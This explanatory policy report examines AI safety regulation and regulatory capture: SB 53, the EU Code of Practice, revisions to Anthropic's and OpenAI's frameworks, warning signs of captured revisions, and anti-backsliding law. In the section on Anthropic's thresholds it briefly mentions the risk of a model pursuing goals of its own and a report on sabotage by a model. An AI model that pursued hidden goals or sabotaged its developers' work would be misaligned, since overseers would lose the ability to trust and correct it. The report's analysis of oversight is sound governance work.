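The best argument for a single standard starts from the fact that a dangerous model threatens people in every state, wherever its developer trained it. Residents of a state with no AI safety law are protected only by other states' rules. A national agency could collect every incident report in one place and draw on intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers that a state office would not receive. Developers would write one set of documents instead of several, which would free safety staff for other work.

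Separate state laws also create a risk of bad rules. Suppose that each of the 50 states has a 2% chance each year of passing a badly designed rule that developers have to follow everywhere, because they cannot easily make a separate model for one state. If the states act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

A national ceiling would prevent this, but it would also let an industry weaken the rule for the whole country by winning once. Suppose three states have equally strict laws that developers follow nationwide, and the industry has an independent 10% chance of weakening each one. The strict standard disappears only if the industry weakens all three, which has a 0.1% chance (0.1^3). Under a single federal ceiling with the same 10% chance, the standard is a hundred times as likely to disappear.

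These numbers are invented, and states do not act independently. New York copied much of California's law, and a national campaign can lobby several legislatures at once. Still, the comparison shows that a ceiling makes more sense if the main danger is excessive rules, and a floor if it is rules that become too weak. Most of the benefits of a national agency, such as shared reports and intelligence, are available with either, but the saving from uniform rules requires a ceiling.

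### Political money and the 2026 elections

Technology companies also tried to influence who would write and revise these laws. In November 2025, while Hochul was negotiating over the RAISE Act, a political committee called Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Bores, who was running for Congress. The committee's backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Such an announcement can make other legislators cautious long before anyone votes.

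Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports that Meta set up two state-level super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. The company put $65 million into its AI campaign for the 2026 midterm elections but later withdrew $25 million.

In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The bill had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, challenged a sitting state senator in the June primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%, which suggests that sponsoring the bill did not hurt him much with Republican voters in that district. The case is poor evidence of industry capture, because the White House stopped the bill and AI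 companies did not seem especially worried about it.

In November Democrats won large majorities in both chambers of Congress. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Voters had many other reasons to change parties, and some may have cared mainly about data centres near their homes, so the result does not show that the industry's spending failed. A federal ceiling will be harder to pass from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A federal floor would still need either the signature of President Trump, whose administration has attacked state AI laws, or two-thirds majorities to override his veto, which Democrats do not have on their own.

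## What happens when AI companies can rewrite the safety rules they must follow?

California and the European Union let the developers of the most advanced AI models write many of their own safety rules. Each developer writes a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the developer tests for and which safeguards it will apply. The developer must follow its framework but can change it without anyone's permission, though it must disclose important changes.

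### Changing a framework in California

Suppose the battery statute had required each operator to write its own inspection schedule and follow it. An operator that promised to inspect every six months and skipped an inspection would break the law. But if it first changed its schedule to every two years and published a reason, it could legally inspect less often, even though more dead detectors would go unnoticed.

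California's SB 53 works in much the same way. The law (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it reduces the risks and how it uses outside testers. The law does not set how strict the safeguards must be.

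The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute does not let the state reject the change. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risks or does not follow its own framework. These penalties do not apply to a developer merely for weakening its framework and honestly giving a poor reason.

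The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge which changes to announce. The 30-day deadline for publishing a change also seems to run from the date of the change. A developer that had promised four weeks of outside testing could cut this to one week on 1 May, release a model on 8 May and publish the change on 30 May. A court might decide that the old version applies until the developer publishes the new one, but the statute does not say so.

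From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. It has no similar duty to review whether the frameworks are strict enough.

### Changing a framework in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following an optional code of practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The relevant chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign it to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The companies write the criteria for this judgement themselves, but they have to justify them.

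A company that updates its framework must record how and why in a changelog. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of "confirming" the update. Confirming means approving the update internally, so the company can approve the new text before the AI Office sees it.

The Code limits what the company can decide by requiring every update to keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". The company must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

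The AI Office cannot veto an update in advance, but it can object afterwards. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the AI Act. A developer that weakened its framework would still have to reduce risks under the Act itself, whereas SB 53 has no separate duty to do so.

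| When a framework changes | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A justification for material changes | A changelog for every update |
| Who sees it | The public within 30 days, with some redactions allowed | The AI Office within five business days, unredacted; the public gets a summary only where needed to manage the risks |
| Minimum strictness | None | At least state of the art |
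| Outside approval | Not required | Not required |

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Companies were revising voluntary frameworks before these laws existed. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, notes that the company used to describe the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". That implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

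Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current as of July, promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of the company's researchers. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. But this promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. In other cases it would "strongly consider pausing", but it does not promise to.

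The old pledge was weaker than it sounded because it had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second also let it do so if a rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because Anthropic then follows its default. The new version did not lower the safeguards Anthropic already had in place.

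In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place, citing a RAND report that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". The policy adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

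Williams and Freund reply that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny, and a report admitting high risk will probably bring less. Other companies might also drop their own pledges. But on balance, Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than maintain a promise they already doubted it would keep.

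Much depends on whether a pause would persuade anyone else to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% when a careful developer leads and 3% when a careless one does. If each is equally likely to lead, the risk is 2%. If the careful developer pauses, the careless one leads with 90% probability, and the risk rises to 2.8%. But suppose there is also a probability *q* that the pause persuades governments to impose safeguards on everyone, which would cut the risk to 0.5%. The risk with a pause is then

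0.5*q* + 2.8(1 − *q*) percent

which is below 2% only if *q* is above about 0.35. Anthropic saw little momentum for federal action on safety in February 2026. Williams and Freund think a pause might have created some.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the pledge, but it did not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and said its older policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly". That description is fair, but the law would still let a developer abandon a commitment openly.

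### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

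The last condition stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. But a rival with very weak safeguards could still give OpenAI a reason to weaken its own substantially. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

If a developer's SB 53 framework included a clause allowing it to weaken its safeguards, using that clause might not count as modifying the framework, because the developer would still be following the published text. The public might then learn about the weaker safeguards only if the clause required the developer to announce them.

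### Do flexible frameworks keep up with the evidence?

Developers defend flexible frameworks by pointing out that AI changes faster than laws do. For example, if a statute had required the biology tests that were useful in 2023, those tests might now be a poor measure of danger, much like the detector in the battery rule that cannot sense the gas from a new kind of battery.

Anthropic's revisions have also gone in both directions. The table gives examples from its changelog, and its classification of some changes is debatable.

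| Version | Stronger | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research | Full testing every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
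| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company | No pledge to keep risks acceptable whatever rivals do |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The company must disclose redactions in its public risk reports | At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

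The 2026 additions mostly require Anthropic to report more or accept more review. These are improvements, especially for models the public cannot use, but they do not substitute for a promise to delay a dangerous release.

Anthropic loosened some of its rules just as the stricter versions would have become burdensome. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). Its new policy doubled the limit to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests were less informative. That is a reasonable argument for more time, but the company was judging its own breach, and a three-day delay does not show that it needed three more months. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put that set of safeguards into effect, arguing that insider theft contributed little to the particular risks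 the standard addressed.

The threshold for automated AI research is a harder case. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement to explain how the risk had been reduced. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it thought the rule did not require one, but the old threshold no longer applied to its next model.

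Anthropic revised the new threshold again in April and July. A model can cross it by replacing the company's researchers or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. The July version makes clear that acceleration does not count if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools but the tools keep it at its old rate, they have doubled the pace, yet the model has not crossed the threshold by this route. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect progress that keeps getting faster, and here the pace might just stay constant. A narrow change to this definition can weaken several commitments at once, because the definition also determines which models are "highly capable", which affects when the promises of delay apply and when Anthropic must seek an outside review.

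By the standard used earlier, a revision is a correction if the people who made it have learned something about the danger that supports it. Anthropic's difficulties with testing partly meet that standard, but its reasons for dropping the pledge mostly do not, because slow governments and careless rivals do not make its own models less dangerous. Those reasons may still be good ones if a pause by one company would make the world less safe, but Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

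Rules can also be flexible without developers alone controlling the changes. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances. That is an argument for letting a public agency revise the rules, but SB 53 does not give an agency that power over the content of frameworks.

### Does "capture" fit?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, so dropping a pledge from it is not regulatory capture, even if the pledge was important. Weakening an SB 53 framework comes closer, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its framework. But the developer can weaken the framework without first influencing an official. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent and action by the industry, and a developer that rewrites its own framework obviously meets both requirements, so meeting them is little evidence of capture.

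The remaining question is whether the change harms the public interest, and the answer depends on which law applies. In SB 53, the legislature states that its intent was "to create more transparency", so a developer that weakens its framework and openly explains why has arguably done what the legislature wanted. The EU Code is meant to keep systemic risks acceptable, so one can judge a weaker framework against that aim even if the developer has disclosed everything.

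If capture occurred in California, it would have happened when the legislature decided to let developers write and revise the frameworks. The legislature noted that the major developers already published such documents voluntarily, and Anthropic supported the law partly because it preserved flexibility. This shows that the design suited at least one large developer, but not that developers caused the legislature to choose it. Testing that would require earlier drafts of the bill and a record of who asked for which changes.

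## What early signs suggest that a revision process is being captured?

In most of the cases so far, capture was not proven, often because the internal drafts that could settle the question were not public. Legislators voting on a revision cannot wait for those drafts, but they can look at how officials are preparing it. The cases suggest seven warning signs that outsiders can often check before a revision is final.

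| Sign | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| No impact assessment | Check whether officials published one before the vote, and whether it estimates the protection people would lose as well as the money firms would save |
| Unexplained urgency | Look for a dated event or legal deadline that explains the hurry, and compare the time allowed for comments with the normal minimum |
| Lopsided consultation | Count the share of meetings and invitations that went to the regulated industry, and compare it with the share for earlier laws |
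| Text that matches industry requests | Work out what share of the changes the industry had asked for, and what share of its requests officials granted |
| Waivers without published reasons | Count the share of waivers for which the agency published the application and its reasons |
| Repeated delays before anyone has tried the rule | Count the postponements, and check what firms had to do to earn each one |
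| Relief wider than the problem cited | List the firms and duties that the problem affects, then count the others that get relief |

A sign is useful only if it is more common in captured revisions than in justified ones. Suppose 80% of captured revisions lack an impact assessment, but so do 60% of justified ones. Someone who put the chance of capture at 50% should then raise it only to 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)) on learning that a revision has no assessment. If only 20% of justified revisions lacked one, she should raise it to 80%. No study covered here has measured these rates, so how much weight each sign deserves is a matter of judgement.

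### Skipped assessments and claims of urgency

The most detailed evidence on these two signs comes from the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about how EU institutions do their work. Civil society groups had complained about three sets of proposals that the Commission treated as urgent and published without an impact assessment:

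- two proposals against migrant smuggling, from November 2023;
- a March 2024 amendment that gave farmers more flexibility in meeting environmental rules, after farmers had protested in several countries;
- "Omnibus I", from February 2025, which amended two laws on companies' sustainability duties. The complaint concerned the one that makes large companies look for human rights and environmental harm in their business.

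The AI omnibus was not among the three cases, despite the similar name. The Commission published it six days before Anjinho issued her recommendation.

The Commission's Better Regulation rules normally require an impact assessment and a 12-week public consultation when a proposal is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has a choice of options. The rules allow exceptions for "political urgency" but do not define it. Anjinho found that the Commission read the phrase so broadly that anything could count as urgent if its leaders said so. The Omnibus I proposal called competitiveness a matter of "critical urgency", while the Commission's website and supporting documents described simplification as a "priority". Anjinho pointed out that urgency and priority are not the same thing. For one of the smuggling proposals, the Commission's explanatory memorandum gave no reason for skipping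 the assessment.

For Omnibus I, the only internal record the Commission could show was an email instructing staff to prepare a shorter document, with no reason given. For the other two cases, it had no written record of the decision to skip the assessment.

The Commission also hurried its own staff. Its departments normally get at least ten working days to comment on a draft law, or 48 hours if it is urgent. For Omnibus I they got less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to the Saturday evening. This internal deadline did not shorten the time the public had to comment. The Commission replied that it held a technical meeting on the Saturday morning and that every department it consulted commented in time. Anjinho still concluded that the deadline excessively limited what the departments could contribute.

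In the farming case, the Commission published its supporting evidence more than nine months after the proposal. By then the amendment had been law for seven months, so the evidence could not have informed the vote. The Commission also failed to keep clear records showing that it had checked the farming and Omnibus I proposals against the EU's climate goals, as the law requires. Anjinho found that these and the other shortcomings together amounted to maladministration.

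The Commission argued that its Better Regulation rules are not legally binding and that each case had objective reasons for speed. Omnibus I postponed duties that would soon have applied, so a slower process would have left companies preparing for requirements that might change. This is a reasonable argument for a quick delay but a weaker one for rewriting the duties just as quickly. The complainants also criticized the Commission for relying partly on its assessment of the original law, which had found broad duties appropriate. If circumstances had changed enough to justify amending the law before companies had to follow it, that assessment was presumably out of date.

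In its reply of February 2026, the Commission agreed to record and explain future exceptions and to consider "more transparent parameters" for urgency. It also said it would try to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal. In April it listed its criteria for urgency, including crises, legal deadlines and a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she welcomed the reply but found it too vague to show that the Commission would fix the problems. She was concerned that the Commission could use "political context" to treat any political priority as an emergency. The promise to record exceptions seemed to cover only those requested by departments, but in these cases the instruction had come from above them. Three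 months may also be too long to wait for evidence, since the farming amendment became law in two months.

The Commission also plans to consult on urgent proposals mainly through calls for evidence, as it did for the AI omnibus. Anjinho doubted this would be enough, because people have to respond before they can see the options the Commission prefers. She will look at this again after the Commission revises its rules.

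The Ombudsman judged only procedure, not whether the proposals were good or whether an industry had captured them. In the smuggling case, officials skipped the assessment and explained the urgency poorly, but nothing in her account suggests that a regulated industry wanted the proposals. These two signs therefore show that officials hurried, but not who benefited. They also tend to appear together, because officials cite urgency as the reason for skipping the assessment, so counting them as separate evidence would exaggerate the case for capture.

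### Lopsided consultation and matching text

The Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations on the farming amendment. It said it wanted to hear from those "directly concerned" and already knew roughly what environmental groups thought. The European Ombudsman rejected the arguments that a change to environmental rules did not concern environmental groups and that there had been no time to ask them. In February 2025, the Commission held meetings on Omnibus I with selected participants, mostly from industry, and could not explain how it had chosen them.

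A high share of industry meetings may not be a sign of capture, because firms often outnumber campaign groups and can afford more staff to attend. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI companies and their allies accounted for 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023. The EU was then still negotiating the original AI Act, which turned out fairly strict. The 84% business share of simplification meetings in 2025 is therefore less striking, although the two counts cover different officials and subjects. A sharp rise in the share between adoption and revision would be better evidence of capture.

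Text that matches industry requests is closer to the decision itself, but counting matches can mislead. If technology companies had made 70 requests in all (an invented figure), the seven matches that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found in the Commission's digital proposals would be only a tenth of what the companies asked for. Researchers also need to check who else made each request. If a patients' group and a manufacturer both ask for a clearer definition, the match is weak evidence of the manufacturer's influence.

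A firm can also influence a revision without this sign appearing. It may make its request in a private conversation, or publicly ask for much more than it wants so that the final text looks like a compromise.

### Waivers, delays and broad relief

Asking whether an agency released enough information for an independent engineer to test a waiver's safety claim is more informative than asking whether it published a reason. A published reason may be boilerplate, and an agency may have good grounds for secrecy, for example if an application describes a security weakness. When offshore drilling waivers had no published reasons, outsiders could count them but could not check whether the alternative methods were safe.

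Colorado postponed its 2024 AI law and then replaced it, so neither side had evidence of how it worked. But delays can be justified, as when American railroads could not install train control in time. A delay is a stronger sign of capture if firms get more time without having to make progress, or if officials give the same reason for a second delay as for the first.

The most useful sign is probably that a revision grants more relief than the stated problem justifies, because this concerns what the revision does and not just how officials prepared it. The president exempted plants from toxic air limits on the grounds that the technology was unavailable, but the exemptions also covered routine leak checks. The AI omnibus went further than was needed to deal with late standards, by keeping systems sold during the delay exempt after it ended.

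Even this sign can have an innocent explanation. Officials may set one date for every duty because it is easier to understand than ten, even if that gives some firms relief they do not need. Officials can also avoid showing this sign by describing the problem vaguely, because almost no relief is too wide for a problem like "competitiveness".

### What the signs miss in AI policy

Most of these signs depend on documents and meeting records, but Wei and colleagues' interviews with experts suggest that much of the AI industry's influence happens elsewhere. The researchers showed the experts a list of channels of influence and asked which currently mattered most in AI policy.

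| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers whom officials listen to | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
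| Media capture: influence over journalists and news coverage | 7 |
| Revolving door, group identity, personal networks, public relations, and influence over private auditors and standards bodies | 3 to 6 each |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

Agenda-setting ranked first, and it leaves few records. For example, companies regularly tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. An official who comes to believe this may propose weakening a rule without any company asking, and a search for text copied from companies would find nothing. One interviewee thought the stage before drafting might be the most important because it determines the law's basic form.

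The counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. Some experts expected the revolving door between government and industry to matter more once such rules existed, so the ranking may be different for revisions.

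In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, avoiding or breaking the law, and influence over research and public debate. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

How often the articles mention lobbying depends heavily on their source. Of the 25 from a collection that researchers had selected for its focus on regulation and capture, 40% mentioned it. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025, and only 3% of those did. Lobbying was probably not that rare. A news agency can report a summit speech the same day, but uncovering lobbying usually takes a longer investigation.

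Readers also disagreed about which mechanisms the articles described. Two members of the team labelled each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but outsiders who distrust one another would find that harder. This is a good reason to define warning signs by things people can count.

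Not all of the 249 instances that Birhane and colleagues count are captured decisions. Their list of mechanisms includes lobbying, which can be harmless or useful, and ignoring existing copyright or privacy laws, which breaks a rule without revising it. They also say their data cannot show whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome.

About half of the articles contained an argument that could justify leaving the industry alone, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15). People who want to fix a bad rule also complain about red tape, sometimes rightly, so such language does not belong on the list of warning signs.

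To find out whether captured revisions display the signs more often than justified ones, researchers would need a sample of revisions that included many nobody had complained about. They could score each one for the signs before its effects were known, then check years later which ones had left people less safe. Interviews and news reports cannot provide this comparison.

### Scoring two revisions

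The two revisions of the battery rule show how the list can go wrong. The new detector test made warehouses safer, and the change to inspections every two years made them more dangerous. Suppose the agency prepared these revisions as follows.

Night staff have been switching off the old detectors, so the agency hurries to approve the new test. It publishes its records of the problem but no impact assessment, and allows ten days for comments instead of the usual 60. Nine of its ten meetings are with operators and detector makers, and the final text closely follows the trade association's draft. Meanwhile, the agency lets 12 warehouses install new detectors early, without publishing its reasons.

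The agency takes more care over the inspections. It allows the full 60 days and publishes an impact assessment that covers both costs and safety. But the assessment repeats the association's claim that detectors "rarely fail" and leaves out the agency's own failure records and its economists' estimate of the fire damage. Again, nine of the ten meetings are with the industry, and the text follows the association's draft. The association had complained that engineers were scarce in remote areas. Only 15 of the country's 100 warehouses are in such areas, but all 100 get the longer interval between inspections.

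| Sign | New detector test | Two-yearly inspections |
|---|---|---|
| No impact assessment | 1 | 0 |
| Unexplained urgency | 0 | 0 |
| Lopsided consultation | 1 | 1 |
| Text that matches industry requests | 1 | 1 |
| Waivers without published reasons | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated delays before anyone has tried the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Relief wider than the problem cited | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The justified revision scores worse than the unjustified one. Lopsided consultation and matching text do not distinguish the two, because the operators lobbied for both. The missing assessment and the unexplained waivers count against the justified revision, because an agency hurrying to fix a danger may skip steps that it follows carefully when it has bad data and plenty of time. Only the breadth of the relief correctly singles out the unjustified revision.

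These details are invented to test the list, but real cases are similar. The smuggling proposals showed two of the signs even though no industry was visibly involved. Congress raised the bank threshold in 2018 after a long public debate and with a published estimate of the bill's cost to the government, yet the case for going as high as $250 billion was weak.

The signs are therefore useful for deciding which evidence to ask for, but adding them up is a poor way to reach a verdict. In the battery example, the nine industry meetings and the matching text are enough to justify asking the agency for its own detector records in both cases. Those records support the new test but contradict the claim about failures used to argue for inspections every two years.

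## Which safeguards have stopped safety rules from being weakened?

Among the safeguards governments have tried, the two with the clearest record are laws that forbid agencies to weaken a standard and courts that require agencies to give reasons for a repeal. Both have blocked particular rollbacks by agencies, but neither prevents a legislature from changing the law. The evidence for public advocates, employment limits, meeting logs and sunset clauses is weaker.

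### A legal ban on weaker standards

An anti-backsliding provision prohibits a regulator from replacing a standard with a weaker one. The best-documented American example concerns energy use, not safety. In 1987 Congress set minimum efficiency levels for household appliances and required the Department of Energy to review them. The law bars the Secretary from issuing "any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a covered product, or which "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency". After a review, the department can therefore only keep or tighten a standard.

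The main court test was the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). In January 2001 the Department of Energy published a rule that raised the minimum rating for central air conditioners from about 10 to 13, starting in 2006. The rating measures cooling per unit of electricity, so an air conditioner rated 13 uses about 23% less electricity than one rated 10. The new Bush administration postponed the rule twice without taking comments. In 2002 it lowered the new minimum to 12, as the manufacturers' trade association had asked. An air conditioner rated 12 uses only about 17% less electricity than one rated 10.

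The department argued that the ban did not yet protect the higher standard because it applied only after the rule's official effective date, which the department had suspended, or after the department had finished reconsidering the rule. The court pointed out that the department controlled both events, so it could put off the ban forever. It ruled that the ban protects a standard from the day the department publishes it. The 13 rating therefore stood, although manufacturers did not have to meet it yet. The EU and Colorado loosened their AI laws at the same early stage.

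The Clean Air Act has a similar provision, known as an anti-backsliding provision, that protects people's health. After the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed how it measured ozone pollution, it removed a safeguard from its rules for reviewing new sources of pollution. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that removing the safeguard violated the provision.

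### How the ban fared in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced 24 actions to loosen or remove efficiency and water standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) describes two of the department's arguments that the ban did not prohibit these actions. One is that the ban protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, and the other is that it does not cover products the statute itself does not list.

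Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) argues that the rollback is illegal, starting with the wording of the ban. The first argument is also hard to reconcile with the air conditioner case, because the court protected a 13 rating that the department itself had set. But other appeals courts do not have to follow that decision.

The table shows how different ways of weakening the programme had fared by autumn 2026.

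| Action | Does the ban apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The department proposes to rescind 17 product standards | Yes, unless courts accept the department's arguments | None final by September 2026 |
| Congress voids three recent standards | No, it binds only the Secretary | Done in 2025 |
| The department says it will not seek fines under the commercial water heater standards for units made before October 2027 | No, the standards stay the same | Policy announced in May 2026 |
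| The department makes new standards harder to adopt | No, existing standards stay the same | Proposed in July 2026 |

The count of 17 comes from Joanna Mauer of the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency standards. She is quoted in The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*. In November, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the department as considering the cutbacks. An 18-month delay is consistent with the ban deterring the department, but the department may have had other reasons to wait.

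Congress voided the three appliance standards under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent agency rule without facing a Senate filibuster. Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California’s Clean Air Act Waivers* explains that the agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule. All three standards would have tightened the requirements, so voiding them returned appliances to the previous levels.

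The July 2026 proposal shows how a ban on weakening can leave room for policy drift. A new standard would have to cut a product's energy use by 10% or save a large fixed amount of energy over 30 years. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents this threshold as a way to lower costs and protect consumer choice. A consumer advocate quoted in Walton's *DOE wants to ‘permanently end’ appliance efficiency requirements* (2026) called it an "obstacle course of restrictions". The Congressional Research Service found that an earlier, lower threshold would have blocked 14 of the 26 rules made between 2013 and 2017. But those 14 accounted for only 8% of the energy saved, which gives the idea of a threshold some support.

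If the department repealed an efficiency standard, states could still require the same level under their own laws. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks* offers them a model law for doing this. An earlier bill, printed in a report by the U.S. House of Representatives, would have blocked such laws by treating a revoked standard as still in effect for the purpose of overriding state law, leaving manufacturers with neither a federal nor a state requirement.

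The drawback of the ban is that the department cannot undo a standard that turns out badly. In 2016 it estimated that the strictest option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units of energy over 30 years, but five years later it cut the estimate to 0.25 quadrillion. If better data showed that a standard already in force was not worth its cost, the department would still have to keep it unless Congress changed the law. According to Supply House Times' *Air conditioner standard set at 13 SEER*, the air conditioner manufacturers had similarly complained that the 13 rating would raise prices, leading people to keep older, less efficient units and some poor or elderly people to go without cooling.

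A ban also works best when one number measures how strict a rule is. In the battery example, a ban on longer gaps between inspections would have stopped the change from six months to two years. But if the ban covered any "weaker" detector requirement, operators and neighbours could argue for years about whether the new test was weaker than the old rule, which named one type of detector. The test gave operators more choice, but it also found leaks sooner.

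### Making agencies give reasons

Courts can also block a repeal that the agency has not justified. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required new cars to have either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. Its car safety agency rescinded the requirement in 1981, under a new administration. The agency doubted that the rule would save many lives, because manufacturers planned to use self-fastening belts in nearly all cars and owners could detach them.

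In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had acted arbitrarily when it rescinded a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency had argued that the rule might do little for safety because most carmakers planned to install automatic belts that people could detach, but it had not considered requiring airbags instead. The Court also held that an agency needs a reasoned analysis to rescind a rule, just as it does to adopt one.

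The Court's decision kept the requirement for automatic protection from being abandoned, but left the department and Congress to decide how strict the rule would be. In 1984 the department reinstated the requirement, while promising to drop it if enough states required seat belt use. Congress finally required airbags in a law passed in 1991.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) limited what an agency must show when it changes a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even a single swear word on television as a possible violation. The Supreme Court upheld the change five to four, ruling that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily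 on the old policy.

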